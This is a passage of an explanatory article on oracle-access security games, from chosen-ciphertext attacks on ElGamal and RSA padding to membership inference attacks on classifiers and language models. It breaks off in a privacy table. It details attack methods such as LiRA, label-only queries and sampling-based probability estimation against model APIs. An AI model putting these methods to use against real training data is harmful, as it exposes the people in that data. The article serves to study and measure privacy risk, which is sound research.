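# Oracle-access security games as models of what attackers of machine learning systems can do

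## How cryptography defines an attacker by permitted queries

An oracle-access security game is a mathematical description of an attack on a system that holds a secret. It specifies the secret, the queries the attacker may send to the system, and the condition under which the attacker wins. Cryptographers developed the method in the 1980s because they needed a definition of "secure" before they could prove that encryption schemes were secure. Researchers later applied it to attacks on machine learning systems, where many attackers similarly cannot see inside the system but can send it inputs and study its outputs.

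Machine learning already described an attacker's access as white-box, grey-box or black-box, and people disagree about whether a list of permitted queries describes it better. The disagreement matters because small details of an interface can decide whether an attack succeeds. A server that returns one more number with each reply, or a different error message for one kind of bad input, may reveal something its owner meant to keep secret. The method of listing permitted queries began in encryption, where its parts are easiest to see.

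### The indistinguishability game

A public-key encryption scheme has two keys. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext, but only the holder of the secret key can turn it back. A secure scheme must do more than prevent others from recovering full messages, because an eavesdropper who can't recover any full message might still be able to tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no".

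The cryptographers Goldwasser and Micali required indistinguishability, meaning that even an attacker who picks two messages should be unable to tell which of them a ciphertext encrypts. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai et al., 1998) describes this as an experiment with two parties. The challenger sets up the system, holds the secret and answers queries. The adversary is any algorithm that stays within its stated limits on access and resources.

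1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin for a hidden bit b, encrypts m₀ if b = 0 or m₁ if b = 1, and sends the adversary the result, the challenge ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess at b, and wins if the guess is right.

The messages must have equal length because encryption is not expected to hide length. Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure success by the advantage, which here is twice the probability of winning, minus one. A guesser has advantage 0, an adversary that is right three times in four has 0.5, and one that is always right has 1. The scheme counts as secure if every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the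 keys grow longer.

A security game is a probability experiment that measures how often the adversary would win over all the random choices. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, warns newcomers against reading a game as a procedure to execute. The definition alone rules out deterministic encryption, because the adversary could encrypt m₀ and m₁ itself, compare both results with the challenge, and win every time. A secure scheme therefore has to mix fresh randomness into every ciphertext.

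The oracles determine what else the adversary may ask for during the four steps. An oracle is an interface that answers one defined kind of query without showing how it computed the answer, and the number of calls the adversary may make is its query budget. For public-key encryption, the important oracle is the decryption oracle, which takes a ciphertext from the adversary and returns the plaintext. Bellare and colleagues distinguished three levels of attack by when the adversary may use this oracle.

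| Attack | Decryption queries before the challenge | Decryption queries after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plaintext (IND-CPA) | none | none |
| Non-adaptive chosen ciphertext (IND-CCA1) | any ciphertext | none |
| Adaptive chosen ciphertext (IND-CCA2) | any ciphertext | any ciphertext except the challenge |

IND stands for indistinguishability. Cryptographers call CCA1 the lunchtime attack because the attacker is like an intruder who uses the decryption machine while its owner is out, but loses access before the target ciphertext arrives.

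The exception in the bottom row of the table is necessary because an adversary with unrestricted decryption could submit the challenge itself, read the message and win against any scheme. No scheme could then satisfy the definition, as LibreTexts' *Defining CCA Security* explains. Cryptographers call this attack a trivial win, and a game that allowed it could not be used to tell good schemes from bad ones.

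The exclusion can seem unrealistic, since an attacker with a decryption device would presumably be able to use it on the one ciphertext it cares about. Bellare and colleagues raised this objection and replied that a very similar situation does arise when protocols use encryption to exchange session keys. They added that the scenario should not be taken too literally, since its purpose is to pick out schemes that designers can safely build into larger protocols. The exact wording of the ban also matters. In *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA*, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009) showed that, for public-key encryption, several ways of writing it do not all give equivalent definitions.

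### One scheme, two lists of oracles

ElGamal encryption shows how much a scheme's security can depend on a single oracle. All the arithmetic below is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The numbers are small enough to check by hand. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every key, and a real one would use a prime hundreds of digits long.

All arithmetic in this example is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The public base is g = 2. The key holder picks the secret key 6 and publishes 2⁶ = 64 ≡ 18. To encrypt the message 9, a sender picks a random number, say r = 3. The first half of the ciphertext is 2³ = 8. The second half is the message multiplied by a mask, which is the public key raised to the power r. The mask is 18³ ≡ 13, and 9 × 13 = 117 ≡ 2, so the ciphertext is (8, 2). The key holder can rebuild the mask by raising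 the first half to the secret key, since 8⁶ ≡ 13. Dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 16, because 13 × 16 = 208 ≡ 1, so the key holder recovers the message by computing 2 × 16 = 32 ≡ 9.

Suppose the adversary has submitted the messages 9 and 3 and receives the challenge (8, 2). Without a decryption oracle, it cannot tell which message was encrypted, at least in a large group, because the mask looks like a random number. With a decryption oracle, it can double the second half of the challenge and submit (8, 4), which the rules allow because it differs from the challenge. The oracle computes 4 × 16 = 64 and returns 18, the remainder modulo 23. The adversary halves this and answers that the challenge hides 9. This method is right every time, so a single query raises the adversary's advantage to 1, even though it never learns the secret key or the random number r.

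The doubling trick works in a group of any size. The same ElGamal scheme is secure, under its standard hardness assumption, when the attacker has one list of oracles, and completely broken when the attacker has another. The algebra behind the attack is also useful. Keeler and Smyth describe how the Helios voting system uses a variant of ElGamal to add up encrypted votes without decrypting any individual ballot, which is possible because anyone can combine ciphertexts in a predictable way.

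The choice of base also matters. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are the eleven nonzero squares modulo 23, which include 9, 3 and 18. If the scheme accepted every number from 1 to 22, an adversary could submit one square and one non-square and work out from the ciphertext which one was encrypted. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe this attack, which also has advantage 1 and needs no decryption query.

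### Reductions and separations

The claim that ElGamal is secure against an attacker without a decryption oracle rests on a reduction, a proof that turns any attack on one game into an attack on another, with a stated loss. Here the other game is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, in which the attacker receives g, gˣ, gʸ and Z, where x and y are secret and random, and must tell whether Z is gˣʸ or a random member of the group. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can do this in a suitable large group.

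Suppose an adversary wins the chosen-plaintext game against ElGamal with advantage A. The reduction runs this adversary as a subroutine. It gives the adversary gˣ as the public key, receives two messages, chooses one by a coin toss, and returns gʸ paired with the chosen message times Z. If Z is gˣʸ, the pair is an ordinary ElGamal ciphertext, and the adversary guesses the coin toss correctly with probability (1 + A)/2. If Z is random, the pair contains no information about the coin toss, so the adversary is right half the time. The reduction answers "real" whenever the adversary guesses correctly, so it gives that answer more often when Z is gˣʸ than when Z is random, by a margin of A/2. An attack on ElGamal with advantage 0.1 would therefore give a margin of 0.05 on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

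The same argument fails once the adversary may ask for decryptions, because the reduction does not have x and so cannot answer. Much of the difficulty in this kind of proof is that the reduction must simulate, without the secret, every oracle the adversary may query. According to Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, this problem gave rise to the lunchtime attack. Naor and Yung, who introduced it, could not simulate the decryption oracle after the challenge had appeared, so they restricted the adversary to queries before it. Authors sometimes choose an oddly specific threat model because they can complete the proof under it.

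Bellare and colleagues used reductions to organize the competing definitions of security, treating the adversary's goal and its access as independent choices. Besides indistinguishability, they considered non-malleability, where the adversary wins by producing a new ciphertext whose plaintext is meaningfully related to the hidden one. Copying the challenge does not count, because it would be a trivial win. Turning (8, 2) into (8, 4) is enough to break non-malleability, and it requires no decryption query. Two goals and three levels of access give six notions, and for every ordered pair, they determined whether security in one sense guarantees security in the other.

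Non-malleability implies indistinguishability at each level of access. The converse holds only at the top level, for adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. As the ElGamal example suggests, this is because an adversary that can produce a related ciphertext can have the oracle decrypt it and so learn something about the challenge. IND-CCA2 is therefore at least as strong as the other five notions, and the paper recommended that "CCA" should mean the adaptive version from then on.

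Among the weaker notions, security in one game does not always imply security in another. A proof of this is called a separation, and the usual way to get one is to build a scheme that is secure in the first game and deliberately insecure in the second. For example, any scheme that resists lunchtime attacks can be changed so that it encrypts the message and, next to it, the message with every bit flipped, while decryption ignores the second half. Bellare and colleagues proved that the new scheme still resists lunchtime attacks, but anyone can swap the two halves of a ciphertext to obtain a valid encryption of the flipped message. For random k-bit messages, this attack has advantage 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is practically 1.

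The separation proves that resisting lunchtime attacks does not guarantee that a scheme is non-malleable. Nobody would deploy the scheme used in the proof, and the result does not show that any real product is weak.

Changing only the number of permitted queries can also change the security notion. Phan and Pointcheval counted decryption queries before and after the challenge separately, and showed that neither kind can replace the other. For any numbers m and n, they constructed a scheme that is secure if the adversary has at most m queries before the challenge or at most n after it, regardless of how many it has at the other stage. An adversary with m + 1 queries before and n + 1 after can break the scheme. It needs the first m + 1 to find a special plaintext and the other n + 1 to confirm that the challenge contains it. Early queries help the adversary choose its two messages well and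 late ones help it examine the result, so a single total may not capture a relevant difference between attackers.

### An oracle that answers with one bit

In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that ordinary web servers leaked enough information about decrypted messages to make chosen-ciphertext attacks practical. For years, many people had regarded these attacks as theoretical because no sensible operator would let strangers decrypt ciphertexts of their choice.

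The encryption scheme was RSA with the padding format PKCS #1. RSA encrypts a number m as c = mᵉ modulo n, where n and e form the public key. The sender first pads the data to a fixed pattern: a 0 byte, a 2 byte, at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 0 byte, and then the data. A server running SSL 3.0, the protocol that secured web connections at the time, decrypted what it received and checked the pattern. If the pattern was wrong, the server sent an alert and closed the connection; otherwise it continued. An attacker who sent a made-up ciphertext never saw any plaintext but could see whether the server rejected the padding, so the server acted as an oracle with a one-bit answer.

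RSA has the same weakness to multiplication as ElGamal. If the attacker multiplies an intercepted ciphertext by sᵉ for a number s it chooses, the result is an encryption of m × s. If the server accepts this ciphertext, the attacker learns that m × s modulo n starts with the bytes 0 and 2, and so lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2⁸⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ and k is the length of n in bytes. That rules out most candidates for m. The attacker then chooses another s based on the remaining candidates and repeats the process until only one is left.

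Almost all the queries come at the start. By Bleichenbacher's estimate, a random number has the right format about once in 364,000 tries for keys of the usual length, and the attack needs to find around three such numbers. After that, the attacker can choose s so that each halving of the remaining range takes only about eleven queries. For a 1024-bit key, the total is roughly 2²⁰, a little over a million. In trials with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys against an oracle he built, Bleichenbacher needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The attack lets the attacker decrypt or sign a chosen message without learning the secret key.

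Hal Finney tested three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the padding. Another also checked the length and version number, but it sent different alerts for different failures, so an attacker could still learn whether the padding was valid. Only the third leaked nothing through its alerts. Bleichenbacher also pointed out that merging the error messages may not be enough. If a server verifies a signature only when the padding is valid, its reply takes longer in that case, and an attacker can detect valid padding by timing the replies.

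The formal definitions account for this attack fairly well, even though a full decryption oracle looks unrealistically powerful. An attacker with that oracle can work out the padding bit from its answer, so a scheme that is secure against this attacker is also secure against one who learns only the padding bit. Bellare and colleagues, writing for the same 1998 conference, cited the attack as proof that RSA with this padding fails even the lunchtime definition. Their game already included a decryption oracle before most engineers believed that attackers could have one.

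According to a textbook that Oregon State University publishes online, a security definition must explicitly include implicit channels such as response time before anyone can prove something about them. A decryption oracle that returns only a plaintext or an error does not model response time. Leaks through something other than the intended answer are called side channels, and they have been very hard to close. Twenty years after Bleichenbacher's attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, found the flaw in almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains and demonstrated it by signing a message with the private key of Facebook's HTTPS certificate. Kario (2026), in *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification*, now calls for completely abandoning the padding that the attack exploits for encryption, and notes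 that attackers can reliably detect timing differences of a few processor clock cycles over a network if they collect enough samples.

### From ciphertexts to models

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A system that returns only "cat" gives a hard label. Language models work similarly, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most customers reach large commercial models through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a company's servers accept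 from outside programs.

White-box access usually means that the attacker has everything, including the parameters. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters. In cryptographic terms, "black-box" does not specify an oracle, because it covers both an API that returns three probabilities and one that returns the word "cat". How much this vagueness matters is part of the dispute over these terms.

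The labels also conflate what an attacker knows with what it can do. In the ElGamal game, the adversary knows the prime, the base, the public key and both candidate messages whether or not it has a decryption oracle, so the two versions differ only in the adversary's abilities. Sometimes, though, knowledge gives an attacker an ability. Anyone with a public key can encrypt any message, so the chosen-plaintext game needs no encryption oracle, whereas the game for a scheme with a single private key must explicitly provide one. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can run the model and answer any prediction query without asking the company.

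An attacker who can read a model's parameters may be less able to change its behaviour than one who cannot. Some companies sell fine-tuning, a service that trains their model further on data the customer uploads. The customer can change how the served model behaves without seeing its parameters. A thief with a stolen copy can read every parameter but cannot alter the model that the company serves. By the usual labels the thief has greater access, but the customer is better placed to plant a hidden behaviour in the served model.

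## Membership inference as a game

Researchers first used security games in machine learning to study what a model reveals about its training data. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of such games by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, traces the practice to a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues on attribute inference, where the attacker knows part of a record and tries to work out the rest. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri and colleagues, 2016) introduced a different attack, where the attacker has the whole record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues tried this on models trained through the commercial services Google Prediction API and Amazon ML.

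Membership can be sensitive even when the record is not secret. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns that the neighbour has cancer.

### The membership experiment

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned membership inference into a game that later researchers have mostly kept or modified:

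1. The challenger draws n records independently from a distribution D. These form the training set S, and the challenger trains a model on them.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin for a hidden bit b.
3. If b = 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b = 1, it draws a fresh record z from D.
4. The adversary receives z, n, D and access to the model. It outputs a guess at b, and wins if the guess is right.

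As in the encryption game, the advantage is twice the probability that the adversary is right, minus 1, so an adversary that is right 60% of the time has advantage 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The advantage also equals the true positive rate (the share of members that the adversary calls members) minus the false positive rate (the share of fresh records that it calls members). For example, an adversary that answers "member" for 70% of members and 50% of fresh records has advantage 0.2.

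A cryptographer can make an adversary's advantage negligible by choosing longer keys. Ordinary training has no equivalent of key length, so researchers report the size of the advantage.

The simplest attack calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. This works because models often overfit, meaning they do better on their training data than on new data. If a model is right on 100% of its training records and 70% of new ones, the attack wins with probability 1/2 + (1 − 0.7)/2 = 65%, so its advantage is 0.3, the gap between the two accuracies. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. They constructed a malicious training algorithm whose models barely overfit but still reveal membership to anyone who knows how to query them.

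### Changing one line

Yeom and colleagues did not specify what "access to the model" means in step 4. Salem and colleagues collected other researchers' versions of the game and showed that many differ from the original by a line or two.

| Changed line | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|
| The adversary receives the model itself | Someone whose own device runs the model |
| An oracle returns a probability for every class | A customer of an API that reports scores |
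| An oracle returns only the most likely class | A user of a spam filter |
| An oracle stops answering after N queries | A customer with a quota |
| The adversary adds records to S before training | A contributor of poisoned data |
| The adversary chooses the challenge record | An attacker who looks for the most exposed person |

An oracle with a query budget of N takes two lines of pseudocode. The challenger keeps a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each call. The oracle returns the most likely class while the counter is at most N, then an empty symbol. Salem and colleagues point out that most published games set no such limit and so describe an adversary with unlimited queries and computing power.

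The game can also let the adversary choose the challenge record. The challenger draws n − 1 records, the adversary names one more, and a coin flip decides whether the challenger completes the training set with that record or a random one. A sensible adversary names an outlier, such as a record so unusual that the model would classify it correctly only after training on it. The adversary's advantage then measures the risk to the most exposed person, whereas Yeom's game measures the average risk. If the adversary also chooses all the other records, the game becomes the one underlying differential privacy.

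Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that the meaning of the result also depends on what the challenger keeps fixed between repetitions. If the model stays the same and only the records change, the result measures how much one released model leaks. If the record stays the same and the challenger trains a new model each time, the result measures the risk to one person from the training method. Two reported accuracies of 60% may therefore measure different things.

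Step 4 also gives the adversary the distribution D. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a "black-box" adversary that can draw on the data distribution and replicate the target's architecture and training algorithm, but can't see the training set or the parameters. This may be realistic if attacker and victim use the same training service, but few people would infer this much access from the term "black-box".

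### Labels instead of scores

Early attacks relied on confidence scores, which tend to be higher for records the model trained on. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that removing the scores from the API is a weak defence if the attacker can make enough queries.

Their attack measures how much an input must change before the label changes. In logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary, this distance gives the same information as the score. The model computes a number w·x + b from the input x and converts it into a probability. The distance from x to the boundary is that number divided by the length of w. If the length is 4, a confidence of 88% corresponds to a distance of 0.5 and a confidence of 98% to a distance of about 1. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship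 in neural networks. One version of the attack starts from a misclassified point and moves along the boundary towards the target record, using only labels. Another version, which needs fewer queries, adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same.

The comparison of the attacks used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the other three datasets hold shopping records, hospital stays and location check-ins.

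| Dataset | Correct means member | Attack with scores | Attack with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |

The two kinds of access differ mostly in how many queries an attack needs. On models trained on 2,500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based one. Those queries cost about 25 cents at the time. With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attack still beat the simple attack by 4 percentage points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that a quota would help, since an attacker can open several accounts. The formal oracle's budget of N covers every query the adversary makes, but a real server can only count queries per account.

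The same experiments broke a defence called MemGuard, which alters the scores but never changes which class has the highest score. On all four non-image datasets tested, MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to 50% but did not affect the label-only attack's success. An attacker who receives scores can always use a label-only attack, because the scores reveal the label. MemGuard's designers had tested it against particular score-based attacks, whereas a security definition covers every adversary with the stated access.

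These models were small and badly overfitted. On CIFAR-100, the simple attack's 83.5% accuracy implies a gap of 67 points between training and test accuracy. Reducing overfitting doesn't always make a model harder to attack. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on shifted copies of each image, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, but an attack that queried the same shifts also became more accurate. *OSLO* (2024) proposes a one-shot attack but still describes attacks based on the distance to the boundary as the state of the art for label-only access.

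### Where the non-members come from

In step 3 of Yeom's game, the fresh record may by chance already be in the training set S. An adversary that calls it a member then loses, which seems unfair. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by drawing non-members only from outside S. Yeom and colleagues had warned against doing so, because an adversary could then gain an advantage by knowing which records are likely to be in S, without learning anything from the model.

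Salem and colleagues give an example in which half of all records are identical, say blank forms, and the other half are spread evenly over many different values. The adversary ignores the model and answers "member" if and only if the challenge is a blank form.

A record picked at random from S is blank half the time, so the true positive rate is 1/2. A non-member can be blank only if none of the n training records is blank, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Even then, the challenger may pick a different record, so the false positive rate is below 1/2ⁿ and the advantage is above 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ. With ten training records, the advantage exceeds 0.499, and the adversary guesses correctly about 75% of the time. In Yeom's game, a fresh record is also blank half the time, so the same strategy has advantage 0.

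How much this matters depends on how often records repeat. An adversary that ignores the model can gain an advantage of at most the probability that a fresh draw from D matches a training record. That probability is at least about one half in the blank-form example and practically zero for photographs. Under Yeom's rule, even a perfect adversary's advantage can't exceed one minus that probability. For image classifiers the choice makes almost no difference, which may be why Niu and colleagues still used the flawed version in September 2026. In research on language models, a similar mistake has produced some badly misleading results.

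### Finding a few members reliably

An adversary that identifies 20% of members and never labels a non-member as a member has advantage 0.2. So does an adversary that says "member" for 70% of members and 50% of non-members, but the first is much more dangerous to the people in the training set. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should stop judging attacks by average accuracy. They compared two hypothetical attacks, one that perfectly determines membership for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless.

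A record's loss is a penalty that training is designed to reduce, and it is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. A simple attack from Yeom and colleagues classifies a record as a member if its loss is low. On a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, the attack was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which it ranked as most likely to be members. Its success came from identifying non-members, some of which had very high loss. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and at that rate the attack found no members.

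The trouble with a single threshold is that some records are easy. A model may be confident about a clear picture of a horse whether or not it trained on that picture. The likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, therefore estimates what the target model's score for this particular record would be in either case:

1. The adversary draws many training sets from D, half of them with the record z and half without, and trains a reference model on each. (Many papers call these shadow models.)
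2. It asks each reference model for the probability p of z's correct class and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. It fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on z, and another to the rest.
4. It queries the target model on z and divides the density of the observed value under the first distribution by its density under the second. If the ratio is above a threshold, it says "member".

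Suppose the target model gives the correct class a probability of 98%, which becomes 3.89 on the new scale. If models trained on z average 4 and the others average 2, both with standard deviation 1, the observed value is about six times as likely for a member. For an easy record with averages of 4.1 and 3.9, the ratio is close to 1, so the same 98% is almost no evidence either way. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on this value can find more members at the same false positive rate, provided the fitted distributions are right.

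At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA with 256 reference models found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. Shokri and colleagues' attack found 0.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same rate. The improvement looks much smaller in average accuracy, which was 63.8% for LiRA and 59.6% for Shokri's attack. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks would do well at low false positive rates.

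The list of oracles hardly reflects how much computation LiRA needs. LiRA can work with a single query to the target, whereas the label-only attack needs thousands, but it requires training 256 models. Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes, so training them one after another would take about 26 hours, though the adversary can then reuse them for every record. An offline version uses only models trained without the target record, so the adversary can train them in advance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online version's.

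The fair coin in step 2 also makes attacks look more reliable than they may be in practice. At LiRA's true-positive and false-positive rates on CIFAR-10, about 99% of its accusations are correct if half the candidates are members, but only about 46% are correct if one candidate in a hundred is a member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concluded that earlier work had overstated the attack. LiRA's precision (the share of accusations that are correct) fell substantially when members were rare and the developers had used standard methods against overfitting. Its scores still ranked records usefully, so the paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to identify a small set of members in a single run.

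### Results on language models

For a language model, the record is a text, and the basic attack averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

LL(x) = (1/L) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text, although the text may just be predictable. To correct for this, the Zlib attack compares the model's loss with the size of the text after ordinary file compression.

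Many early results overstated how well attacks worked. A widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words and never queried a language model found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed with the benchmark. As in the blank-form problem, but on a larger scale, the adversary didn't need the model, because the members and non-members differed in topic and writing style.

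Wang and colleagues fixed it by using open models whose developers had published copies saved during training, along with the order of the training data. They counted texts the model had processed before a copy was saved as members and later texts as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so both groups came from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. None of the attacks did significantly better than guessing.

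*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reported somewhat better results from 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The best attacks, including Zlib, averaged an AUC of 0.68. Zlib's AUC was 0.59 on data from the first stage of training, 0.78 on the middle stage, and 0.67 on the last. The type of text explained the differences better than the stage did, since curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else.

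The two studies built their non-member sets differently. Shi and colleagues removed candidates that overlapped with the training data, but Wang and colleagues object that filtering only the non-members can make the two groups differ. When Shi and colleagues checked for such a difference, a word-counting classifier scored 0.50, which is chance level. Differences in vocabulary therefore probably don't explain their results, though a subtler difference is harder to rule out. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

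None of this settles whether language models leak little or the attacks are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this question by running LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack. Doubling the reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped.

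LiRA clearly beat guessing, but under typical training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the training data raised the AUC considerably. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 when the model saw each text once and 0.744 when the researchers halved the data and showed the model each text twice. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes over the data. This suggests that customers' fine-tuning data, which is often small and repetitive, is more exposed than the data of the main training run. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, draws the same conclusion from earlier work.

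An attacker who can recognize a text as a member can't necessarily get the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one training set, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues estimated that extracting even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

LiRA can also miss a lot of memorization if it uses only a text's total loss. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) kept each token's loss separate and modelled how the losses vary together. In one test at a false positive rate of 0.01%, this uncovered up to 87.5 times more memorization than the ordinary version. An attacker can therefore learn much more from an oracle that returns the loss of each token than from one that returns only the total.

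### What deployed APIs answer

Almost all of these attacks need the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text the attacker supplies. Many commercial services don't offer this. An API that reported log-probabilities only for the tokens it generated would not provide it either.

According to Zhou and colleagues, membership inference requires access to log-probabilities. They sorted attacks on language model services into 25 classes, and membership inference is one of only three for which they cite no representative study on a production service. Shokri and colleagues had already attacked commercial classification services in 2016, so language model services largely lack the interface that made the attack practical against classifiers.

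The survey's entry is slightly too pessimistic, because some attacks need only the generated text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents an attack based on models' tendency to reproduce word patterns that were common in their training data. The paper tests the attack on closed OpenAI models and finds GPT-4o more resistant than older ones. On existing benchmarks, it reports results comparable to or better than those of attacks with much fuller access. Wang and colleagues' criticism applies to any of those benchmarks that took members and non-members from different periods.

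Other researchers try to estimate the missing probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from how close the generated tokens are in meaning to the real ones, using a relationship calibrated on an open model. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only generated continuations and doesn't know how the service splits text into tokens. In principle, an attacker can estimate a word's probability by requesting a continuation of the same text many times. If the word comes next in 30 of 100 samples, its probability is about 0.3. But a word with probability 1 in 10,000 appears only about once in 10,000 samples, and the attacker has to estimate probabilities for many words in a text. Extra queries can therefore replace scores, as with image classifiers,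 but the number needed can become very large.

The usual labels for attacker access are little help here because papers define them differently. Shi and colleagues call access to token probabilities grey-box, while Hayes and colleagues call attacks that use the model's loss black-box. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026), black-box means that the attacker sees only generated text. An attack that is black-box in Hayes and colleagues' sense may be impossible to run with generated text alone.

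Even if an API returns everything an attacker wants, measuring an adversary's advantage requires a challenger who knows the value of b. With a commercial model, only the company knows what was in the training data. Outside researchers have to guess from publication dates, which is how WikiMIA went wrong. The strongest attacks also require training reference models that resemble the target, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes this training as the main obstacle to routine use. The company already has the model's data, training code and parameters, so it is much better placed than any customer to test its own model with these attacks.

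## Privacy guarantees tested against attackers with different access

A company that tests its model against every published membership attack still can't rule out an unpublished one. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, is a guarantee about the training algorithm that covers every possible attacker. It requires adding random noise during training, which tends to make the model less accurate. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with extremely broad access, so researchers have kept the training algorithm fixed and varied the attacker to see how much a more ordinary one can learn.

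### The distinguishing game

Salem and colleagues write differential privacy as a game in which the adversary picks all the data:

1. The adversary chooses n − 1 training records and two candidate records, z₀ and z₁.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin, adds z₀ or z₁ to the other records accordingly, and trains a model on the result.
3. The adversary receives the model and guesses which candidate the challenger used.

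In Yeom's membership game, the challenger draws the data at random. Here the adversary knows everything about the training set except one bit. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Changing one record can therefore make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This limits the adversary's advantage. Suppose δ is 0 and the adversary answers "z₁" with probability p when that is right and q when it is wrong. The definition requires p ≤ e^ε × q, and it requires 1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p) for the opposite answer. The gap p − q is largest when p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and q = 1/(e^ε + 1). With δ included, the advantage is at most

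(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

| ε (with δ = 0) | e^ε | Largest possible advantage | Largest share of right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

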